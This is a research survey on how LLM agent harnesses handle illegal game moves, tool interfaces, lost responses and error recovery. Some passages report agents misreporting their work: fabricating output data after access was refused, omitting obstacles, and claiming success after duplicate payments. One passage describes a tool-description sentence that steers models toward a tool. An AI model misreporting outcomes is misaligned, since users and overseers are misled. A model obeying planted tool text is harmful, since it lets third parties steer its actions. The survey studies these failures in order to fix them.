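Let *L(G)* be the set of outputs that the grammar allows and *A(s)* the set of actions admissible in state *s*. Constrained decoding guarantees that the action is in *L(G)*, but it guarantees admissibility only if everything in *L(G)* is also in *A(s)*. A grammar compiled from a schema stays the same, while *A(s)* changes with every move.

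In chess, far more moves are well-formed than legal. A grammar for moves like d5e4 allows any pair of different squares, which gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 moves, not counting the extra notation for pawn promotion. Only 20 of these are legal in the opening position.

A harness could build a new grammar each turn from a list of admissible actions. This works for chess, where a standard program can compute the list, and for ALFWorld, which can supply one. It is less practical for an airline database. A grammar that contained every existing reservation number would rule out JK9019 if no such booking existed, but would still let the agent name another customer's booking.

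### Illegal moves in games

Games isolate this last check well because their rules are public and a program can decide whether each move is legal. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small Google model from 2025, in a chess competition on Game Arena, where language models play each other.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that gives the model the position and all earlier moves, but no list of legal moves. If the model's move is illegal or unreadable, the harness replies that it is invalid without giving a reason. The model has three retries and loses the game after a fourth failure.

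Under this rule, occasional random slips would almost never cause a loss. If 5% of attempts were illegal and each retry were independent of the last, four failures in a row would occur about once in 160,000 turns. For illegal moves to cause most of a model's losses, the failures must cluster, probably because a model that has misread a position tends to misread it again.

Records of later games fit this explanation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted retries for ten leading models of early 2026 and DeepSeek V3.2. The best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 per game, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only 10% to 20% of them came in the first half, when a model can still rely on memorised openings. A frequent error was to propose a move that left the king in check.

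*LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani and colleagues, makes legal moves easier to find but the protocol harder to follow. The model can ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it uses ten conversation turns without moving, or fails three times within a turn to give a valid action. Even against an opponent that moves at random, these failures ended 71.9% of games played by models without special training in reasoning and 24.4% of those played by reasoning models. These averages cover 44 models and exclude others that lost every game this way.

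Two variations on the experiment suggest that much of the difficulty was in operating the tools. When the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so that making a move was the only action left, o4-mini at low reasoning effort scored 96.7%, up from 73.3%, over 30 games in each condition. A score of 50% means as many wins as losses.

In the other variation, several models proposed an action and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the final one. Groups of only GPT-4.1-mini never beat the random player. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were strong reasoners but often broke the protocol. When either model contributed proposals, every game ran to its natural end and the win rate was well above what those models achieved alone. The reasoning models had evidently been choosing good moves but failing to submit them properly.

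Newer models make far fewer illegal moves. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent leaderboard, records the share of moves that were legal on the first attempt. The figures below are from November 2026, and "high" and "medium" refer to reasoning effort.

| Model | Released | Games | Legal at first attempt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | November 2022 | 299 | 47.8 |
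| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 211 | 83.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 27 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | December 2025 | 62 | 99.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8 |

Much of the gain comes from reasoning before the move. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, made legal moves 97.2% of the time at high effort and 93.1% with reasoning switched off. Newer models do not always make a higher share of legal moves, since GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model from 2023, reached 99.6%. Even small error rates matter over a whole game. A model that makes legal moves 98.2% of the time would attempt at least one illegal move in about half of its 40-move games if the errors were independent, and in fewer if they cluster.

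Results from ordinary games may also overstate how well models follow the rules. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models on randomised positions unlike those in normal play. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of them, although it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as in familiar positions. The paper gives error rates below 1% for people applying the same rules. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and its successors may do better.

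How often a model makes illegal moves also depends on the rule involved. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which uses positions from the board game Ludo, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice roll would have carried a piece past the final square. Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves about 40% of the time overall, but made none when it had rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already in play. An average rate can therefore hide a single rule that the model regularly gets wrong.

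### AutoHarness

If a program can decide which moves are legal, a harness can reject illegal ones before they reach the game. Someone normally has to write that program for each game. Lou and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash write it instead, using feedback from the game.

The model writes two Python functions. `propose_action` takes the text of the board and returns a move, and `is_legal_action` takes the board and a move and returns true or false. The first versions usually contain mistakes, so the system improves them in rounds:

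1. It selects one of the versions written so far.
2. It runs that version in ten parallel copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
3. It collects up to five failed steps with their error messages and gives them to the model together with the code.
4. The model writes a new version, which joins the others in a tree.

When the game rejects a move, the model revises `propose_action`. It also revises `is_legal_action`, but only if that function had classified the move as legal.

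In the first step, the system selects a version by Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each version's quality, measured here by its share of legal moves. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the version with the highest draw. Versions with good results are picked often, but little-tested ones still get an occasional turn, so the system does not settle too early on one flawed approach. The search ends when a version makes only legal moves or time runs out.

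During play, Gemini-2.5-Flash chooses the move itself and `is_legal_action` checks it. If the function returns false, the harness prompts the model again with a warning that the previous move was illegal.

Lou and colleagues applied the method to 145 one- and two-player games from TextArena, a collection of text games, after removing any lists of available moves. The search took an average of 14.5 rounds in the 32 games they later used to evaluate play, and chess was among the slowest at 64. The finished code made only legal moves in test runs of 1,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each of the 145 games.

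Across 16 two-player games, Gemini-2.5-Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, lost 38.2%, and drew the rest. In 16 one-player games, Gemini-2.5-Flash earned an average reward of 0.745 with the checker and 0.673 without it, compared with 0.707 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

The abstract's claim that the harness prevents all illegal moves is based on test runs of the generated code. When the language model chose the moves, some illegal ones still got through in seven of the 16 one-player games. In the fifteen puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, 96.59% of moves were legal, up from 84.70% without the checker. A likely reason is that the test runs covered only moves the code itself proposed, while the language model also tries others, some of which the checker wrongly approves.

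Preventing illegal moves can do little to improve play. On the same puzzle, the checker removed most of the illegal moves, but the average reward rose only from 0.107 to 0.162. Lou and colleagues also had Gemini-2.5-Flash write code that chooses every move, with no language model involved during play. This code scored 0.597 on the puzzle. Across all 16 one-player games it averaged 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, although GPT-5.2 played each game only five times. The researchers did not try this on two-player games, where the code would also have to anticipate an opponent.

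A stronger model may need a checker only in unusual games. GPT-5.2 at high effort made no illegal moves in 14 of the 16 one-player games, but in peg jump only 77.78% of its moves were legal, compared with 98.25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash with its checker.

Each checker works for one game, so every new environment requires a new search. The search works only if it can make illegal moves freely and the game reports each one. A live booking system meets neither condition. A mistaken trial call could change a real reservation, and the search would not discover the airline's four conditions for cancelling, because `cancel_reservation` returns no error when a call violates them.

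## What a tool interface tells the agent and what it hides

A tool call can run without an error and still be wrong, which Xu and colleagues call a contract mismatch. An agent may end the run instead of submitting its answer, or submit an explanation when the checker requires a bare value. A shopping agent may type its price limit into a search field that takes only keywords.

All three calls fit their schemas. A search query only has to be a string, and "waterproof sneakers under 90 dollars" is a string. The agent has to learn what belongs in the field from the tool's name and description, and if these don't make it clear, it has to guess. Including a price limit is a reasonable guess, since some shops' search engines would understand it.

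Xu and colleagues repaired many of these mismatches by rewriting descriptions. In WebShop, they told the model to search with short keywords and leave out the budget. In the airline domain, they explained that the flight search accepts only an origin, a destination and a date, so the agent has to compare prices, travel times and free seats itself. In retail, they clarified that customers can still return an item marked as unavailable, because the mark applies only to new purchases.

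In the database tasks, these repairs mattered much more than the rest of the harness. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 16.9% fewer of those tasks without the layer that contains the repairs, and 3.1% to 4.6% fewer without any one of the other layers. The repair layer also supplies the exact table and column names, so clearer answer formats explain only part of the difference. In WebShop, removing this layer lowered performance by 4.4%.

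### Names, descriptions and arguments

Much of the recent evidence on tool interfaces concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that applications use to connect language models to tools on servers from many developers. The model receives each tool's name, description and argument schema, but not its code. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 856 tool descriptions from 103 servers. The scores showed at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions and an unclear statement of the tool's purpose in 56%.

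A tool for historical share prices shows how an incomplete description can lead an agent to fetch more data than it needs. The description offers a choice between a `period` argument and "start and end", but doesn't list start and end as arguments or give a date format. When a user asks what happened around last March, the agent uses `period` and fetches several years of data. When the tool instead lists `start_date` and `end_date` as arguments and states their format, the agent requests only the weeks it needs.

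Fuller tool descriptions do not always help. When Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite defective descriptions, the success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but it fell in 16.67% of cases, and agents took 67% more steps. Leaving out the usage examples made no statistically detectable difference.

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) changed one part of the interface at a time. They gave five current models a request and several tools that could all fulfil it, then recorded which tool each model called. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of one argument, so choosing at random would give each a 50% share. Renaming `to` as `recipient_id` reduced the altered tool's share to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model, probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal number and the request contained an email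 address. Renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The drop for `recipient_id` disappeared when both tools had the same written explanation of the field.

These choices are preferences, not errors, because either tool would have sent the email. In another experiment, the models did make errors. The request asked for a copy to a second person, and only one tool had a `cc` field. All five models chose that tool every time. But when its recipient field also had the misleading name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials, and otherwise called the tool that could not send the copy. The researchers switched reasoning off or to its minimum and did not execute the calls, so an agent that reasons first, or sees the result, might do better.

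Tool names had little effect. When tools for creating an issue (a task or bug report in a software project) differed only in name, four of the five models chose the first one listed in 79% to 96% of trials. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had found the same bias in GPT-4.1, which used the first of two identical tools correctly in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%.

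They also took two identical tool descriptions and added a sentence to one, claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. With the order balanced, GPT-4.1 used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. A model that sees only the description cannot check such a claim.

### The number of visible tools

A long list of tools gives the model more chances to choose wrongly, but a short one may omit the tool it needs. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A search program ranked 370 functions for each of 120 requests, and the model saw either the top five or a shorter list, which averaged 2.2 functions. When the right function was in the list, the model chose it 87.1% of the time from five and 93.1% from the shorter lists. But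 the lists of five contained the right function more often, so the model chose correctly slightly more often with them overall, at 73.3% against 71.7%.

For the 23 requests where the program had ranked the right function second to fifth, five tools led to the right choice 60.9% of the time and the short lists about 48%. The short lists reached 76.8% only on requests where they contained the right function, which was 62% of the 23. The much larger apparent gap between 60.9% and 76.8% therefore compares different sets of requests.

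The function of the extra tools seems to matter more than their number. When *ToolDreamer* (2025), a study of tool search, added randomly chosen irrelevant tools, GPT-4.1's performance stayed roughly steady from 10 tools to 128. Repantis and colleagues instead used the five functions that most closely matched the request, from a collection that contains near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. Some of the choices they counted as wrong may therefore have worked.

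In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, agents given the full catalogue of 170 tools scored 9.8 points lower than agents given a basic set of six, and used 19% more tokens. Scores did not fall steadily as the catalogue grew, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the drop. The paper's explanation is that many of the added tools do similar analyses with different units or averaging methods, and agents combine the results as if they were comparable.

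### A payment whose response is lost

A better description could have helped the agent avoid the errors discussed so far. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) examines cases in which an agent understands the tool perfectly and still cannot know what to do next. Wang calls a tool callable if an agent can identify the operation and write a valid call. A tool is operable to the extent that its interface also lets the agent continue safely when something goes wrong, which may require information about what the call did.

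Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer's card $80 for an invoice. The service charges the card, but the connection drops before its response arrives, and the harness reports a timeout. The agent would have received the same timeout if the request had never reached the service. Retrying may therefore make the customer pay twice, while stopping may leave the invoice unpaid.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the effect channel, through which a call changes the world, from the response channel, through which the agent learns of the change. If a payment goes through but the response is lost, an agent that takes "no response" to mean "no effect" will pay again.

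None of this requires randomness. An environment that drops the response to the third payment in every run is still deterministic. The agent has difficulty because the observation leaves out part of the state, namely whether the charge went through.

### Operational ambiguity and the one-half bound

Wang defines operational ambiguity as a situation in which two histories look the same through the interface but have no safe next action in common. Let *u* and *v* be two complete accounts of what happened, including events the agent could not observe. Let *h*(*u*) be the record that the agent has before it after *u*, and *S*(*u*) the set of next actions that are safe after *u* and consistent with the task. With Wang's symbols changed to fit the earlier notation, the interface is ambiguous between *u* and *v* if

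$$h(u) = h(v) \quad \text{and} \quad S(u) \cap S(v) = \varnothing.$$

In the payment example, *u* is the history in which the charge went through, and *v* is the history in which it did not. If the agent can only stop or charge again, *S*(*u*) contains stopping and *S*(*v*) contains charging again.

Wang concludes that no decision rule can guarantee a correct next step in both histories. The definition also yields a number. A decision rule π assigns probabilities to actions on the basis of the record alone. Since the record *h* is the same in both histories, so are the probabilities. The chances of acting safely are

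$$P_u = \sum_{a \in S(u)} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad P_v = \sum_{a \in S(v)} \pi(a \mid h).$$

No action appears in both sums, and the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. Therefore

$$P_u + P_v \le 1, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \min(P_u, P_v) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

An agent that always stops is safe with probability 1 if the charge went through and 0 if it did not. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide between stopping and charging again is safe with probability one half in either case, and no rule has a better worst case. A stronger model has the same limit because the record is the same in both cases, so however much the model reasons, it will stop with the same probability in each.

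The bound limits what an agent can guarantee, but the agent can still be right most of the time. If 90% of timeouts followed a successful charge, an agent that always stopped after a timeout would be right 90% of the time, and a model that knows payment systems well might well adopt that rule. It would leave the invoice unpaid in the other 10% of cases.

The bound also does not apply if some action is safe in both histories. Asking a human to check may be one, if the task allows it. Whether an interface is ambiguous therefore depends on the agent's other tools and on which outcomes are acceptable.

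### Revealing the state or making a repeat harmless

An interface can remove the ambiguity by revealing the state. If the agent can list the card's recent charges, it will see a different record for each history and can then charge the card again only if the payment is missing.

When a write times out, an agent can check whether it went through before retrying. This works if the lookup is up to date and the original request is no longer in transit. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in LIMBO, a deterministic simulation of six services, including billing and email. When an acknowledgement was lost but the agent could look up the result at once, the strongest models, instructed to do everything exactly once, duplicated only 0.5% of writes. Weaker models duplicated 18%. But when the timed-out request was still in transit, the lookup found nothing, the agents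 tried again, and the original then arrived too. The strongest models produced a duplicate in 56% of these episodes.

Li proves that lookups cannot solve this problem without a known limit on the delay. If a decision rule always completes the task within time *T* when the original request is permanently lost, it must do so by sending the request again. If the original is instead delayed by more than *T* plus any lag in the lookup, the agent sees the same observations through time *T*, so it also resends the request, and both take effect. Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit.

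The other remedy leaves the state hidden but makes one action safe whichever history occurred. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "paid" is idempotent, but charging a card is not. A service can make a charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent attaches to the request. The service carries out only one request with each key and answers any repeat with the original result.

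| Next action | The charge went through | The charge did not go through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | customer pays once | invoice stays unpaid |
| Charge again without a key | customer pays twice | customer pays once |
| Charge again with the original key | customer pays once | customer pays once |

In LIMBO, accepting keys on every write reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, with no change to the models. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes. Every remaining duplicate involved an agent that had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

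The key has to identify the intended payment rather than the attempt, which can be hard to automate. Mansoor and colleagues' harness computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If an agent deliberately made two identical payments in the same window, both would get the same key, and the service would carry out only one. The researchers report fewer duplicates with their harness, which also looks up the result before retrying. But they had told the comparison agent to retry without checking and to omit keys, so the harness might prevent fewer duplicates for an ordinary agent.

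### AFT-Bench

Wang's benchmark, AFT-Bench ("Agent-First Tooling"), tests how much such features change an agent's behaviour. Each comparison changes only the interface and keeps the task, backend, starting state, injected failure, agent program and model the same. Stronger interfaces can reveal more about a call or attach guarantees to it, but they are not allowed to do the task for the agent. The checker reads the backend's final state, and a refusal counts as correct where the task's rules require one.

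Three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) each attempted six kinds of task, producing 2,385 result rows. The table lists the seven interface mechanisms, with pooled effects for those that had a main comparison.

| Mechanism | What the interface adds | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective discovery | brief entries for all tools, with full schemas only on request | 4,013 fewer tokens of tool text, with no loss in finding the right tool |
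| Resumable invocation | an identifier for continuing an interrupted call | recovery up 100 points |
| Recoverable state | a record of the call that survives a crash | recovery up 100 points |
| Effect semantics | idempotency, and conditions under which a write may run | duplicate effects down 56.9 points, unsafe commits down 50.0 |
| Postcondition verification | evidence of whether the requested result holds | incorrect final claims down 27.8 points |
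| Observable execution | a status that the agent can query | no main comparison |
| Structured outputs | results in a fixed, machine-readable form | no main comparison |

An unsafe commit is a write that goes through even though the data or the agent's permissions have changed since the agent last checked. A conditional write prevents this by running only if the record still has the version that the agent read. Wang repeated the tests of duplicates and unsafe commits on a persistent SQLite database, where the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe commits, and the stronger ones produced none.

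In the tasks behind the two 100-point effects, the benchmark interrupted the call or erased the agent program's memory of it, then removed the mechanism designed for that fault. Every agent recovered with the mechanism and none did without it. This confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often an agent would need it.

Wang makes the same reservation about all the effects, which apply only once a failure has occurred. The benefit in practice depends just as much on how common the failure is. If one payment in 1,000 went through but lost its response, a 56.9-point reduction in duplicates would prevent about one duplicate in every 1,750 payments. That could justify a key for a payment service, but it would hardly change an agent's success rate. LIMBO copies the conventions of real services, including the payment company Stripe's rules for keys, but Li also chose when the faults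 would occur. Neither study measured how often faults occur in ordinary use.

Lost responses also cannot explain the failures in τ-bench. Its tools are Python functions called without a network, so the agent always gets a response, though it can still misread a tool or break a rule.

Wang's verification tasks included false reports from the tool, such as a success message for a change that had not happened. Access to evidence about the actual state reduced incorrect final claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT. This benefit varied more between models than that of any other mechanism for which Wang gives separate figures. The pooled reduction of 27.8 points is the average of these three results and describes none of the models well.

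According to Wang, the run records show that GPT received the evidence and could use it, but it was more cautious in its final reports and already avoided the false claims that verification would have corrected. Not all agents are this cautious. The agents in LIMBO reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. When a payment has gone through, an agent without evidence can avoid a false claim by reporting that the outcome is uncertain, but the customer still doesn't know that the payment succeeded.

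## Error messages, recovery and repeated actions

When a tool reports a failed call, the agent can repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) matches these responses to four kinds of error. The numbers in the table are standard web service error codes.

| Kind of error | Example | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
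| Transient | A data service is briefly unavailable (503) | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | A file edit fails because the text to be replaced is empty | Call again with the value that the message asks for |
| Unrecoverable | A data service refuses access without a token (403) | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing, or a command ends with an unexplained error code | Depends on the situation: try another path or command, or report the problem |

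A deterministic environment can still produce transient errors, because a failed call can itself change the state. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark for studying recovery. Some of its tools fail on the first call and work from the second. The software keeps track of the first call, but the agent cannot see that it does. In ALFWorld, by contrast, immediately repeating a rejected command never helps.

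Repeating a call is safe only if the call changes nothing or the service ignores duplicates, because a call that seemed to fail, such as a payment, may have gone through.

### One error message delivered in five ways

Woo and colleagues compared five ways of presenting the same error message to a model, to test whether the form matters. Instead of only recording the error as the tool's response, the harness could delete the failed call or restate the error in a user turn, which usually holds a person's messages.

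| Form | Failed call and response | Added text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | kept | none |
| C1 | kept | guidance at the end of the tool's response |
| C2 | deleted | note with guidance, usually at the end of the earlier user message |
| C3 | kept | the same note in a new user turn after the failure |
| C4 | deleted | the same note in a new user turn |

The note gives the tool's name, the arguments and the error text. The guidance is one sentence for each kind of error, for example that the failure is temporary and the same call should now work, except that ambiguous errors get none. Because the guidance states the right response, the scores for C1 to C4 measure whether models follow it, and only C0 measures how well they diagnose an error unaided.

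The researchers ran 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on software that always produces the same output for the same input. They reran 666 conversations, and every one matched the original token for token. Any difference between two forms at the same point in a conversation therefore comes from the form, not chance.

An initial study tested six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on 60 scenarios for each kind of error. When the error was left in the tool's response without guidance, five of the models retried the call after a transient error at most 37% of the time, and one of them never did. These five corrected 2% to 80% of fixable calls, while the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, corrected 98%. When the harness deleted the failed call and restated the error in a note, the five models almost always responded correctly, in most cases even without guidance.

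But Llama-3.1-8B now kept calling tools after unrecoverable errors. Adding the instruction "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the message came in a new user turn after the failed call. A larger model of the same family, Llama-3.3-70B, behaved the same way in the follow-up study, correctly stopping in 95% of cases under C0, 2% under C2 and 100% under C3.

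Two Llama models that failed to stop account for nearly all of C3's advantage over C2. With all models pooled, C3 led by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Without those two, C2 led by at most 0.2 points. C3 and C4 scored within five points of each other, which suggests that the new turn matters more than keeping the failed call, at least in these short artificial conversations.

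Keeping the failed call may help more when the record is longer. The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real sessions of a coding agent. C3 raised the share of correct responses from about 21% to 56% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from about 23% to 58% for Qwen3.6-27B. C2, which deletes the failed call, reached 51% and 46%, respectively. The 30 points come from only six sessions, so the gap between C2 and C3 could easily differ in other work.

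### How much the reply reveals

A harness can't deliver an informative error message unless the environment produces one. Suppose an ALFWorld agent tries to take a mug from a cabinet and gets the reply "Nothing happens". The cabinet may be closed, the mug may be somewhere else, or the agent may not be standing at the cabinet. Each problem needs a different correction, and the agent has to look around to find out which applies. A chess harness that rejects a move without giving a reason is slightly more informative, because the agent knows the move broke a rule of chess.

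An error message can also name actions that would work. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ray and Goyal in which such feedback raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. This requires the environment, or a checker beside it, to compute those actions.

The least helpful reply reports success but returns a wrong result. ToolMaze has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and each task has one version without faults and four with them. A fault is either explicit, where the tool returns an error, or implicit, where it returns a well-formed but wrong value, such as a negative stock count. It is also either temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. An agent recovers if it retries after a temporary fault or finds another route around a permanent one. Some tasks have no other route, and in those the agent should stop.

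The table shows how often agents recovered after encountering a fault, averaged over nine models. The prompt warned them that tools might fail and outlined what to do.

| | First call only | Permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool returns an error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Tool returns a wrong value | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents did worse without the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 77% of the tasks when there were no faults, but an average of 42% with faults and the warning, and 22% with faults and no warning. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points more recovery. Six models that also differ in training are weak evidence for a trend, though the gap between the two figures is large.

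Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, distinguished between noticing a fault and recovering from it. The benchmark, which Woo and colleagues call Loud/Quiet, has 24 tasks in simulated file systems, travel booking, share trading and similar settings. Each faulty run contains one fault. The "loud" faults are a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument, which all produce an error. In the "quiet" fault, the tool changes a number by 20% to 60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field.

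Six models treated the response as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of runs with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% are probably false alarms. The detection rate was nearly the same for all three loud faults, although agents need to handle them differently. This fits Kraishan's explanation that agents react more to the presence of an error message than to the content of a result.

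In this benchmark, Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling the agent to check every result, but detection rose by only 0.6 and 2.5 points for two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, too little to distinguish from chance. The warning in ToolMaze may have worked better because it was more specific about what can go wrong and how to respond. The models and tasks also differ, so the two results don't show how much a prompt can achieve.

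Reasoning before acting did not improve recovery either. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but reached the right final state about as often.

The final state is a noisy measure here, because even two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a missing tool ended in the same state as a fault-free run 39.9% of the time, compared with close to 60% for each of the other faults. The final state can also miss the harm from quiet faults. For example, an agent that reads a wrong account balance and passes it on misinforms the user without changing any record.

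### A recovery layer on the two benchmarks

Woo and colleagues built C3 into the software that runs the model, so C3 works with any agent. The software uses fixed rules to search each tool response for signs of failure, such as a standard error code, and classify the error. If the class is clear, it adds the note and guidance for the next decision.

On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this layer raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from tasks with temporary faults. Qwen3-8B passed 3% of those tasks without the layer and 43% with it. For permanent faults, a pass means only that the model stopped, not that the user got what they asked for.

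The rules gave correct guidance for 29.8% of the explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9%, and no guidance for the rest. A comparison program that knew which fault the benchmark had injected scored a further 16.8 and 18.5 points higher, even though it put its guidance in the tool's response, where models follow it less reliably. Knowing the kind of error seems to matter at least as much as delivering the guidance well.

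The same layer had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, where scores changed by −1.1 and +0.5 points. Woo and colleagues point out that the layer influences one decision, while the score depends on the final state after a long conversation. It also gives no guidance for missing tools, which the rules classify as ambiguous. Kraishan's results suggest that the layer also had little to recover, because timeouts and renamed arguments had hardly affected the final state to begin with.

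### Misread causes and unreported obstacles

An agent can notice a failure and still misunderstand its cause. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which the environment changes partway through the run. For instance, ticket prices may change while the agent is looking for the cheapest flight, or a delivery route may become blocked. A program makes each change when the run meets a set condition. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, solved 35.39% of the tasks.

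The researchers compared successful and failed runs. Failing agents often treated unrecoverable errors as fixable. When a rule barred an action, they changed the call's arguments, although no arguments could make it acceptable. They also often treated fixable errors as transient, such as when an identifier was missing and they repeated the call instead of changing the information in it. Other agents kept following a plan that the change had made impossible. One kept retrying a blocked route without checking the current state of the map.

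Agents also mistook a successful tool call for a completed task. In one run, an agent had to reassign resources after a shortage. The reassignment went through but did not cover the whole demand, and the agent finished without checking. The tool had correctly reported that the call was carried out, but the agent had to check the final state to find out whether the call was enough.

To train a small model out of these habits, Hui and colleagues had a language model edit the example runs. In the edited runs, the agent diagnoses a failure before retrying, looks at the state again before continuing, and checks the result at the end. A four-billion-parameter model solved 25.1% of the tasks after training on the edited runs and 23.1% after training on the originals. The average number of tool calls fell from 32.7 to 15.3. Since the success rate did not fall, many of the extra calls had probably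 been useless.

If an agent can't recover from an error, it still has to tell the user. Woo and colleagues tested this with a coding agent that had to write a result file using data from a service that refused it access. Without the recovery layer, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. In the other runs, it wrote a result file anyway, which could only contain invented data. With the layer, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. There were only six tasks per model, but the difference is large.

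Much stronger models also leave obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. According to its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

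### Why small models repeat a failed call

A wrong response to one error wastes a step or two, but trajectory degeneration can use up the whole run. In the simplest case, the agent keeps sending the same failing command.

If a command fails and changes nothing, only the command and the reply are added to the history *h* from which the agent chooses its next action. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that small models then become more likely to write the same command again, whereas a model that treated the reply as evidence against the command would become less likely to.

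Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with 12 tools. At fixed points in a task, Gumaan measured the probability that the model would write a particular wrong call, before and after that call and its error message appeared in the record. The probability of the wrong call relative to three other possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. When the models always chose the most probable token, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three models in the SmolLM2 family.

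The record could have this effect because the model copies text it has already seen, or because the error message somehow makes the call look attractive. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that reports neither success nor failure. Let *a* be the failed call, *o* the error message and *n* the neutral reply. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid h, a, o)}{\pi(a \mid h)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid h, a, n)}{\pi(a \mid h)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid h, a, o)}{\pi(a \mid h, a, n)}}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

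The left side is the total change in the log-probability of repeating the call. The copying term is the effect of having the call in the record, and the meaning term is the effect of learning that it failed. If the models made good use of the error message, the meaning term would be strongly negative. The total averaged +17.4, which makes each token of the call about 2.8 times as probable. Copying accounted for 83% of the total, and the meaning term was slightly positive. In a second test, on repairing short programs, the meaning term was negative, as it should be, but only slightly, and copying far outweighed it.

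Rewording the error message made little difference. Neither a longer message that named the correct argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably reduced the probability of a repeat. A message that quoted the failed call raised the probability a little, because the call then appeared twice. The probability rose much further after a second identical failure, so each repeat makes another more likely.

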